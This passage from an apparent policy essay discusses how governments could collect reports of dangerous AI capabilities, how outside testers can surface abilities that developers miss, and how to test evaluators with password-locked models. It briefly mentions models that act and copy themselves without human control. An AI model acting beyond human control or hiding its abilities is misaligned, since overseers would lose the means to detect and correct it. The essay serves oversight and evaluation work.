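Congress would require developers to report by set deadlines, with penalties for missing or false reports. Others could voluntarily report what they found, and employees who did so would be protected from retaliation. The coordinator would send reports to standing groups, each with a lead agency. The Department of Health and Human Services might lead on biological weapons, for example, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency on hacking. The coordinator would keep reports about models that can act and copy themselves without human control, because no existing agency is an obvious choice to handle them.

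The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the ability becomes public. This can work only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get access to a model that has it. In one of the drafters' scenarios, a company finds partway through training that its new model can attack the software behind power and water supplies. It tells the coordinator, and the lead agency confirms the result. The company secures the model, then helps the government use it to find and repair the weaknesses. A year later a hostile country has a similar model, but its attacks achieve very little.

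In the other case, university researchers test a virus-design tool before its release. With clever scaffolding and fine-tuning, they get it to design dangerous viruses that the usual checks on DNA orders would miss. They report this, a military laboratory confirms it, and officials work with DNA companies on better checks.

In both stories, somebody finds the ability in time. The drafters openly assume that testing methods exist and will improve, and they do not try to solve the problem of weak tests. Several experts they interviewed were less comfortable with this assumption and thought existing tests could not capture the risks that worried them. The plan includes money for the government to build up its own testing, and the drafters encourage developers to work with people who build scaffolds. But most of the plan concerns what happens after someone discovers an ability.

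Letting outsiders report directly to the government would still help with some missing knowledge, because a developer cannot report what only outsiders know. If a researcher found an ability that the developer had missed, officials could also ask other companies to check their own models for it.

### Whether outsiders can search well enough

Developers could object that no outside team can match the knowledge, time and access of the people who built the model. An outside test that finds nothing could even do harm by making an unreliable result look independently confirmed.

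This is a better argument for giving outsiders more access than for leaving them out. Outsiders can be useful even if they miss more than the developer does, as long as they miss different things. Suppose the developer misses 40% of dangerous abilities and a government team misses 60%. If their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 24%. If the government team finds only what the developer already found, together they still miss 40%. A government therefore gains most from testers with different tools and ideas, and little from paying a second team to repeat the developer's benchmarks.

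There is some evidence that outsiders can do this. METR's general scaffolds did about as well as the companies' own coding products. XBOW knew less about GPT-5 than OpenAI did but a lot about automated hacking, and it seems to have got better hacking performance from the model than OpenAI did. There is less evidence of this in biology.

### Shallow searches and too many reports

A duty to search can also reward companies for only appearing to search. If the law lists twenty tests, a company may run those twenty, file the results and stop. It may even choose the cheapest team that satisfies the inspector. Stelling and colleagues note a related limit of their own scores, which measure whether a company has promised a process but not whether the process is any good.

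A regulator could give a company's testing team a password-locked model and measure how much of the hidden ability they recover. Medical laboratories are regularly tested in a similar way, by having to identify samples whose contents the organiser already knows. This would reward skill at testing rather than paperwork. A team that did well might still miss abilities that arose naturally, but there would be little reason to trust a team that failed to find a planted ability after being told which tasks to examine.

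Stricter duties may also produce more reports than officials can check. If companies face penalties for staying silent and nobody has clearly defined a dangerous ability, they have a strong incentive to report anything that looks suspicious. The 2024 proposal provides for 15 staff and about \$8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. If ten of the staff check reports, each report takes one person two weeks, and each person works 45 weeks a year, they could check 225 reports a year. That would cover the low estimate but less than a quarter of the high one.

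The drafters would manage this by agreeing on a common form and reporting thresholds, and by marking reports from trusted sources as urgent. That would work well for the large companies, which the drafters expect to send most of the early reports, but less well for unexpected discoveries. The ARC-AGI-2 result came from one researcher working alone, and a similar report about a dangerous ability might wait behind hundreds of routine ones from companies that officials already knew. An office could reserve some of its time for reports from unfamiliar sources, and ask those sources for a demonstration that its staff can repeat in an hour.

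Some of the experts interviewed for the proposal feared that many small improvements, each below the reporting threshold, could add up to a serious danger. Regular reports on the main areas of risk would catch this better than reports of sudden jumps. Ten companies reporting on five areas every quarter would produce 200 reports a year, which the office in the example could just about handle if it received nothing else.

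### Preparing without a warning

The developer, the government and every outside tester will probably all miss some abilities until somebody uses them. In the worked example on silence, even much better tests missed some dangerous models. Governments therefore also need defences that work when nobody has warned them.

Many of these precautions are fairly ordinary. Software companies can repair known flaws faster, and hospitals can keep backups that an intruder cannot reach. DNA companies can check whether an ordered sequence could do something dangerous, as well as whether it resembles a known virus. These measures also help against human attackers, so the money is not wasted if the feared AI ability never appears.

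The spread of open models makes such preparation more urgent. Based on models released up to October 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If a company fails to notice an ability in its closed model, an open model may have the same ability by the time anyone reports it, and nobody can recall an open model after its release.

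Governments need warnings as well as preparation, because they cannot afford to defend everything equally well. DNA screening does nothing against an attack on the electricity grid, so officials can spend money better if they know which danger is closest. But some defences take longer to build than any warning is likely to allow. If a government hears of a new hacking ability six weeks before attackers have it, programmers can repair many flaws in that time. A health service cannot replace its old computer systems that quickly, so it has to start before anyone knows which model will make the work necessary.
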